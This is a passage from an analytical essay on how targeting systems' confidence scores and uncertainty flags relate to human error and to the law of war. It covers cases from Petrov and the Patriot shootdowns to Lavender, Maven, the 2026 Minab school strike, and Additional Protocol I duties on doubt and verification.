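Petrov told his superiors the system had malfunctioned. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new. He also found it odd that the alert had passed nearly 30 automatic checks so easily. Radar operators told him they saw no missiles. No attack came, and investigators later concluded the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as launches.

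The reliability rating could not reveal this mistake, because glare that looked enough like a launch would pass the same checks. The five alerts were much weaker evidence than five independent reports, since a single fault could produce them all. Petrov did better than the system because he had information it lacked, including his view of how the United States would start a war.

That view could have been wrong, because an attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have begun with only a few missiles. Petrov later put the odds that the alert was real at about 50-50, but he reported a malfunction without mentioning that doubt. If he had guessed wrong, his superiors would have lost several minutes of warning. The case shows that a high score can be worthless in untested conditions, but not that officers should generally overrule high scores.

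### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot

People can also misread a system that is right. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

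The equipment made that error easier to make. The main display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitudes. Fisher and Kingma (2001) also describe a mix-up over track numbers. The system had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number could get accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

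During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. The Patriot system classifies objects on its radar partly by how they fly, and it can fire with very little human involvement.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and chose to do so.

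The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder for the crew to get a wider picture from headquarters. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms.

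The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The published findings do not mention any indication of uncertainty on the display. A flag showing that the classification was only seconds old might have given the crew a reason to hold fire. But if the target had really been a missile, waiting could have killed them. The flag would therefore have helped only a crew with time to spare or another way to protect itself.

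The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units were keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" in case it had to fire. The battery's software was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire at once, and nobody made a deliberate decision to shoot at that track.

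A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure for the Patriot missile defense system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks that engineers had designed the system to counter. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

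Even a rare error was dangerous because sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken only 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false identifications, compared with nine real missiles. Nearly a third of its missile identifications would have been wrong. There were actually more chances for error than this, because up to 60 batteries could observe the same aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

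### Lavender

Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told the journalist Yuval Abraham that an Israeli system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Abraham published their account in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024.

The rating was a kind of confidence score, but the officers described a process that mostly ignored the uncertainty it indicated. Commanders set the score above which a person became a target, and the threshold changed over time. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The officers said the army then approved its widespread use and didn't require them to examine the underlying intelligence. They spent about 20 seconds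 on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the sample was representative, a 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people means about 3,700 wrong identifications. The check would have caught very few of them, because Lavender sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name, and most of these would also be men. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes each would have taken about 770 shifts, a lot of work but feasible for a large army.

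The 90 percent figure is also an average. If the scores were at all informative, errors would have been more common among people just above the threshold than among those with the highest scores. Reviewers could have used the scores to decide whom to examine longest. Lowering the threshold would have added people with lower scores, so the 90 percent figure would no longer have applied.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It told *+972* that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements. *The Guardian* reported on a 2023 lecture in which a data scientist from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find members of Hamas, but said that people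 made the final decisions. The lecture makes a complete denial hard to accept, but it doesn't confirm the figures of 10 percent and 20 seconds, which still rest on the officers' accounts.

### Maven before the Iran war

Maven's detections needed checking. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon figures showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time.

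Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, and engineers have changed Maven a great deal since then, so they don't measure its accuracy in 2026. Accounts of the Iran war describe how fast Maven works but give no newer accuracy rate. The old figures also don't show whether Maven's confidence fell along with its accuracy, which is what an operator most needs to know.

One early strike involving Maven took place on the night of the October 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on his compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle.

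The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the three men were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but never released the results.

Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi mentions no confidence score or other sign of uncertainty. Maven detected a vehicle, which brought the men to the commander's attention. But a vehicle on a road near a raid could belong to a fighter or to a farm worker, and even a perfectly reliable detection could not have shown which, so deciding that the men were a threat required other evidence.

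Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven in December 2017. He found that civilian harm rose afterwards and found no evidence that Maven had made strikes safer. These findings count against the claim that AI targeting had already reduced civilian deaths, but they are weak evidence that Maven caused the increase.

One reason is that the rules changed at almost the same time. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The number of strikes also grew, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, according to US Africa Command. If each strike had remained equally dangerous, that growth alone would have raised civilian deaths by 80 percent over two years.

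A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven under the same rules. Nobody outside the military can make that comparison, because the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor, and 13,000 within a month.

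A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports.

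The physical evidence also points to the United States. Just Security describes video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the Iranian naval facility next to the school that day, and fragments consistent with the same weapon. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

Satellite images show that the school was recognisable as a separate site. In 2013 it shared a compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. A December 2025 image showed many people playing in the schoolyard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

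The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump said it was possible that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had played a part, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. By late November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so the following account of decisions inside the military comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

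### What officials say went wrong

Bloomberg published the fullest account of the inquiry in September 2026, citing people involved in it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the inquiry's findings as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

The first failure came years before the war. American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. At least some analysts had noticed the walls, separate entrances, playground and sports markings, but nobody added this information to the main targeting database. A July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) summarises press reports that one analyst noted the apparent change to a school as early as 2019. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database. Others reviewed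 the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

Maven then used the old record. According to Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes recounts, it included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

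A team of specialists who might have caught the mistake did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the teams that check targets for civilian harm had been cut by 90 percent.

In this account, AI contributed to the error but did not originate it. Earlier reports gave it a smaller role. According to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, officials told *The New York Times* in March that AI was unlikely to be the cause. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

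The accounts are compatible if one explains where the error came from and the other explains what made its consequences worse. People had failed to update the record, so the label was wrong before Maven used it. Maven could still have made the consequences worse by quickly moving the label into a list of recommendations, where it looked like the result of a fresh analysis. A commander might reasonably treat the recommendation as independent confirmation of the record, but it only repeated the record, so their agreement was not evidence that the label was correct.

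Outdated records have caused similar disasters without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet testified that the databases used to check the target listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and phoned to say so, but the strike went ahead. People working without Maven might therefore still have missed the school.

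Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with targeting at Minab but that a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, though it agrees with Bloomberg's account, which doesn't suggest that the software ordered or carried out the attack. His assessment doesn't establish how much that person could have known. Someone who approves a target because the record and Maven both label it a military base, without comparing old and new images, hasn't really checked it.

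### Did the system flag any doubt?

Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports, citing CNN's sources, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The warnings the sources described concerned the age of the intelligence, not Maven's confidence in its recommendation.

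According to 袁, the warnings appeared in two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and its delayed replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Both showed that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab describes the alerts as embedded in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. None of these accounts says that Maven itself marked the school as doubtful or showed the databases' warnings beside its recommendation.

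The people who saw the warnings may not have been the ones who checked the targets. According to Semafor, reviewers working from old records had no strong reason to question the military label unless they compared current satellite photographs with earlier ones. If CNN's sources are right, the warning about old data was such a reason, and the reviewers either never received it or had no time or instruction to act on it.

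The warning also seems to have covered a large part of the target list, much like the harbour system's standing warning about "attack run", so it did not distinguish the school from the other sites. This helps explain why people ignored the warning but doesn't justify ignoring it, since the obvious remedy for old data is to look at a new picture of each site.

Analysts did update some targets. 袁 reports that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets before the war and in its first weeks, and that analysts prioritized missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces. Many lower-priority entries remained out of date, and some were based on ten-year-old information.

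Updating the records on the most dangerous targets first was sensible, but attacking the others before updating theirs was a mistake. A missile launcher may fire or move within the hour, so waiting for a better look can get people killed. But a building stays where it is, and if the old record was right, the base would still have been there the next day. Waiting would have had some drawbacks, since a surprise attack is most effective at the start and people or equipment can leave a building. But analysts had given these sites low priority, which suggests that the drawbacks were modest.

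Checking them was probably feasible, too. If we assume a proper review takes two hours, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. Spread over three weeks, that is about 12 analysts a day. The full list of possible targets was surely longer than the first day's, but according to the senators' letter, the administration spent weeks planning the war, far longer than the one minute the Patriot crew had to act.

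If the sources are right, the flag was correct and appeared before the strike, and people had time to make the check it called for. The procedure failed because it let commanders approve flagged targets without that check. Better calibration would not have changed this, but a rule that blocked strikes on fixed targets with expired records probably would have.

### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for refreshing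 planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

These changes address the mistake directly. Comparing the database with public maps, for instance, is simple and doesn't depend on the military's own records. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts had hoped for such an automated check, which would send anomalies to a person. At Minab, it might have found a school where the database listed a base.

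Most of the new flags will probably be false alarms, though. Suppose 5 of 1,000 planned targets are really civilian sites, and the new check flags 4 of them along with 10 percent of the other targets. It would then flag about 104 targets, of which only 4 percent are mistakes. So many false alarms could lead reviewers to ignore the flags, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. But at two hours each, reviewing all 104 would take 26 eight-hour shifts, a small effort to prevent four strikes like the one on Minab. The check would miss the fifth site, so it could not replace a routine review of old records.

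Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. When a flag turns out to be right, someone must still update the record, or the wrong label will return the next time planners draw up a list. The 2019 note did not lead to such an update. The published descriptions of the changes don't specify whether a commander can still approve a flagged target without a review, the step that failed in 2026.

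It is also unclear how much the rest of the military has learned from the strike. Damage assessments normally have three stages. The first two were completed within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen. His sources said that Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with people involved, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years.

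Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine makes the decision than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

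## What do law and military rules require when identification is in doubt?

The law of war requires an attacker to verify a target as far as feasible, and to treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains. It sets no numerical threshold for doubt and does not mention software, so lawyers have to work out how a classifier's uncertainty flag affects these duties. US policy adds rules on testing and training but includes little about showing users a system's uncertainty.

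### The treaty rules

The main treaty is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), which lawyers call Additional Protocol I. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 50:** if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.
- **Article 52:** if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a school, a house or a place of worship, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not.
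- **Article 57:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it isn't.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain and France. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Iran and Israel are not parties. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, still applies to all three. It also requires feasible precautions, but states have disagreed about whether it includes the presumption.

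The harbour is a harder case than a school, because Article 49 applies these rules at sea only to warfare that may affect civilians on land. For an attack on a boat at sea, the Protocol requires only "all reasonable precautions". But the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare that experts completed in 1994, exempts small coastal fishing boats from attack while they do harmless work. When there is doubt about whether an exempt vessel is in military use, the manual presumes that it is not.

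These rules apply only in an armed conflict. In peacetime, a navy that fires on an approaching boat has to rely on self-defence, which depends on whether an attack is imminent. An "attack run" label is evidence of an imminent attack but does not prove it.

### How much doubt is enough?

Article 50, read literally, protects anyone whose status is in any doubt. Armed forces resist that reading because almost every targeting decision leaves some doubt. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. France later made a similar declaration about the safety of troops.

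The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, does not demand certainty either. Its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting says that the standard can't be as strict as in a criminal trial, and must reflect the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances. Those circumstances include the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to either side.

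The ICRC therefore lets the stakes affect the standard, as does the threshold for firing based on the harm from each kind of error. But in its 2005 study of customary law, the ICRC warns that soldiers cannot automatically attack anyone who seems dubious, which is roughly the policy that follows from the threshold calculation once a missed attack is harmful enough.

Judges have applied a test of reasonable belief. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. The tribunal did not say how likely it must be that the person is a combatant.

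The United States long denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on West Point's law of war blog Articles of War, quotes an earlier version of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual to that effect. According to another post on the blog, the Manual's reason was that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows. But the Manual also prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

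In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position. The new text requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon presented this change as clarifying existing requirements.

A military lawyer writing in Articles of War objected that the new text does not specify how much certainty is needed to overcome the presumption, and said every practitioner the lawyer had spoken to disliked the change. Michael Meier, another contributor to the series, argued that the presumption already reflected American practice. In a second post, the lawyer questioned whether the doctrine Meier cites supports that claim.

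The lack of a number seems a weak objection, since "reasonable" has no number either and soldiers have to apply it all the time. The change does matter when the evidence is thin. Suppose the commander knows only that a boat triggered a flagged alert, which means about a 4 percent chance of attack. Under the old text, she could act on whatever information she had. Under the new text, she starts by presuming the boat is protected, and a 4 percent chance hardly indicates otherwise.

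### Does a displayed 60 percent count as doubt?

Suppose the screen shows 60 percent for "attack run", just enough to trigger an alert at the harbour. A 40 percent chance of being wrong is doubt in the ordinary sense of the word. If the commander knows nothing else about the boat, that chance is probably also "substantial doubt" under the British test.

But the real chance may be far lower if attackers are much rarer off the harbour than they were in the training data. If one boat in 100 is hostile, a score of 60 percent can mean a chance of about 1.5 percent. The label "attack run" also describes how a boat moves, while the legal question is whether the boat is a military objective and whether the people in it are combatants or civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. A smuggler running from the coastguard can move like an attacker and still be a civilian.

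Schmitt and Schauss have a good case for rejecting fixed thresholds, because the law requires a judgement on all the information available, and the classifier's score is only part of it. A commander whose screen shows 60 percent may have little doubt left if she also has an intercepted order to attack and the boat has ignored three warnings. Another commander may see 95 percent but have good reason to doubt it because a patrol crew reports nets and a child on deck. A threshold of, say, 90 percent would misrepresent both judgements, and it would tempt people to treat a score of 91 percent as permission to fire.

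This reply works much better for a single decision than for a system that produces thousands. An army that chooses the score above which people become targets has already adopted a numerical threshold. If about 10 percent of the people above it are wrongly identified, as officers said of Lavender, that error rate is part of the information available. A reviewer can't reasonably start by assuming that an entry on that list is right, even if it looks ordinary. A known error rate should therefore determine how much checking each entry gets, even though it can't show whether a particular entry is correct.

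In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC argued that AI systems should support human decision-makers and not replace them, because the legal duties fall on people. On that view, a person must make the legal judgement however high the classifier's score is.

### Does a flag oblige a further check?

Article 57 requires a check when one is feasible, whether or not the classifier flags uncertainty. A flag affects how easily a commander can justify skipping that check. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, even slight doubt obliges those who decide on an attack to call for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance.

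Together with the British declaration, this gives two thresholds. A little doubt is enough to require another look, but only greater doubt that remains after looking forbids the attack. The earlier calculations also set a much lower threshold for looking than for firing.

How much a commander has to do depends on what counts as "feasible". When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that feasible precautions are those that the circumstances, information and means available at the time allow, as the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank records. Other states have said much the same. If a boat the classifier has flagged is nine minutes out and a patrol craft can reach it in time, sending the craft is feasible. If the boat is 90 seconds away, it isn't, and the commander has to decide with the information she already has.

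"Everything feasible" can't require checking every boat when a crew has 59 alerts and time for only 14 checks. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor accepted that commanders need some discretion over which resources to use, but it also wrote that they must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. For a force that uses a classifier, that arguably includes making sure the classifier's flags reach someone with the time and authority to act on them.

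### Who answers for a flag that nobody acted on?

Ignoring an uncertainty flag can break the law of war without being a war crime. In the Galić case, the tribunal held that an attack on civilians is criminal if it is deliberate or reckless, but not if it is negligent. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court criminalizes "intentionally" directing attacks at civilians, which is harder to prove than recklessness.

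In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook the hospital for a different building that the Taliban held. A US inquiry found that some personnel had violated their rules of engagement and the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people but did not treat the attack as a war crime, because the errors were unintentional.

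In cases like this, a flag is evidence of what the commander knew. If she sees the warning "the camera cannot identify this vessel", has time to send a patrol and fires anyway, she will find it hard to call the result an honest mistake. The evidence is weaker if the same warning appears on every target, though that is a poor defence if there was time to check them all.

A commander who never saw an uncertainty flag is judged on what she could reasonably have known. The committee that reviewed the NATO bombing took this approach to the attack on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It advised against holding the aircrew responsible because they had received the wrong target, and thought it inappropriate to assign criminal responsibility to senior leaders because another agency had given them wrong information.

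Other people may still be held responsible for the missing flag. Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so it can apply to a staff officer who deleted the caveat from a briefing. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's violation if they had information from which they should have concluded that it was going to happen and did not take feasible steps to prevent it. A senior officer who approved a procedure that hides flags might be responsible under that rule, but prosecutors would have to prove much more than that the procedure was badly designed.

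A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of what any individual knew. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid China $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the damage to the building.

I don't expect buying a classifier that shows no uncertainty flags to be legally safer, even though nobody could be blamed for overlooking a flag.

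Britain's declaration refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available", and the classifier's display is only one of those sources. A navy that knew its classifier performed poorly on attack runs, but left that warning off the display, could hardly argue that the information was unavailable.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It is stricter about testing. Weapons must go through realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and officials must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. For a classifier that loses accuracy in fog, this monitoring could matter more than any information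 shown to the operator.

The directive also requires training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with "transparent feedback on system status". That status clearly includes a broken camera and might include low confidence about a particular boat, although the directive doesn't specify this. Its nearest equivalent to abstention is a rule that a weapon must stop or request operator input if it can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended. Those limits concern time, area and similar constraints, and the rule doesn't mention doubt about what the target is.

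The directive's research priorities include establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. So the Pentagon accepts the idea of numerical thresholds for a whole system, even though the law sets none for a single decision.

A larger gap is that the directive covers only weapons. A harbour classifier that only alerts an operator may fall outside it, and so may Maven when it only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would close much of this gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite.

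The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI and a curriculum to teach national security staff what AI can and can't do. It doesn't mention showing uncertainty to users. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the memorandum also revokes Biden administration guardrails that the White House considered too restrictive.

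Carrying out rules on testing also requires staff. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that government auditors found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed and that nearly half of its responsible AI plan was unfinished. The outlet is minor, so the figures deserve some caution.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest call for something like a flag, but it is research and not binding. It recommends testing decision-support systems under different operational conditions and telling users where the systems perform well and poorly. Following that recommendation at the harbour would produce the standing warning about "attack run".

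### Minab, Congress and the Geneva talks

The UN mission found that an American airstrike hit the school at Minab, but whether the people who approved the target broke the law depends on what they knew and what they could have checked. Article 52 lists schools among the places to be presumed civilian in cases of doubt, but that presumption does little if the planners had no doubt because their records listed the site as a base.

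The duty to verify would have applied anyway, and with weeks to plan, comparing old and new satellite images seems to have been feasible. If commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date, as officials told reporters, they also had reason for doubt. That would make a strong case that they failed to take the precautions customary law requires. The case for a war crime is much weaker, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone meant to hit a school.

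At a congressional hearing on AI targeting on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is a problem for any rule that requires only a human decision. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). That authority is worth having, but it doesn't give the person who holds it more time or more recent imagery.

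The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for rigorous testing and for training that helps people understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. It covers decision support as well as weapons, but it isn't binding and doesn't call for systems to flag their uncertainty.

In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as more talks with no firm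 commitment. Even a binding treaty might not cover the harbour's classifier, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and the classifier leaves the decision to the commander.
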